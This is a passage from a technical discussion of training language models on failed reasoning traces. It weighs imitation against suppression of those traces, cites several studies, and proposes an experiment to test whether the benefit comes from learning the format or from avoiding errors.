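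SFT on correct traces: s + c

SFT on failed traces: s + e

Contrastive loss with weight α on failures: (1 − α)s + c − αe

For a base model that has not yet learned the format, s is large. Imitating failed traces provides all of it, while a contrastive loss with α = 1 provides none. After enough SFT, the model already writes in this format and s is close to zero. Imitating failed traces then adds mainly their errors, and suppressing the traces removes those errors. The same failed trace can therefore be useful as an example early in training and as a counterexample later.

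Several results fit this pattern. REDI applied its penalty after SFT, whereas SimPO, which probably started from a base model, collapsed on Countdown. Training only on a model's own failures worked best when the model could already solve most of the problems. In Yu and colleagues' study, failures were the poorest substitute for correct traces when the student was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the only student that was already instruction-tuned. Nemotron-8B got worse when trained to imitate weak traces but improved when trained on comparisons between them.

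Misra and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo-2-1B on eight three-line additions with wrong answers, such as 655 + 115 = 26, and then used GRPO to reward right answers over wrong ones. The model reached 69.3% on GSM8K, compared with 35.0% for GRPO alone and 60.7% for GRPO after SFT on the full set of correct GSM8K solutions. The eight examples can have taught the model little except the layout that the strict answer checker required.

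The decomposition leaves out interference between the parts. Because of gradient entanglement, penalising e can also make the model less likely to produce sound steps, which is why it mattered so much which step Setlur and colleagues chose to penalise.

### An experiment that would settle the question

*Terminal-World* (2026) compared imitating, dropping and suppressing the same failed runs by terminal agents. Imitating them worked best, followed by dropping them and then suppressing them. The failed runs covered harder tasks and included useful recoveries from errors, so dropping them removed useful examples along with the mistakes. Suppression used a negative SFT loss (gradient ascent), which is cruder than bounded losses such as unlikelihood fine-tuning, so the result may not apply to them.

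A useful experiment would compare four ways of handling the same failed traces: imitating them, removing them, masking their harmful steps, and suppressing them with a tuned, bounded penalty. It would apply each treatment to both a base model and one that had already trained on correct traces until its accuracy plateaued. If the decomposition is right, imitation should work best for the base model and suppression for the trained one.

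Correct and failed traces would have to come from the same problems and have similar lengths. People or a strong model would first remove right answers that the verifier had rejected from the failed traces, then sort the rest into local slips and failures of the whole approach. Every run would train on the same number of tokens, and one control would replace the failed traces with additional correct ones. Repeating each run with several seeds would show whether the differences are real, and counting unreadable answers separately from wrong ones would show whether the differences come from better reasoning or better formatting.
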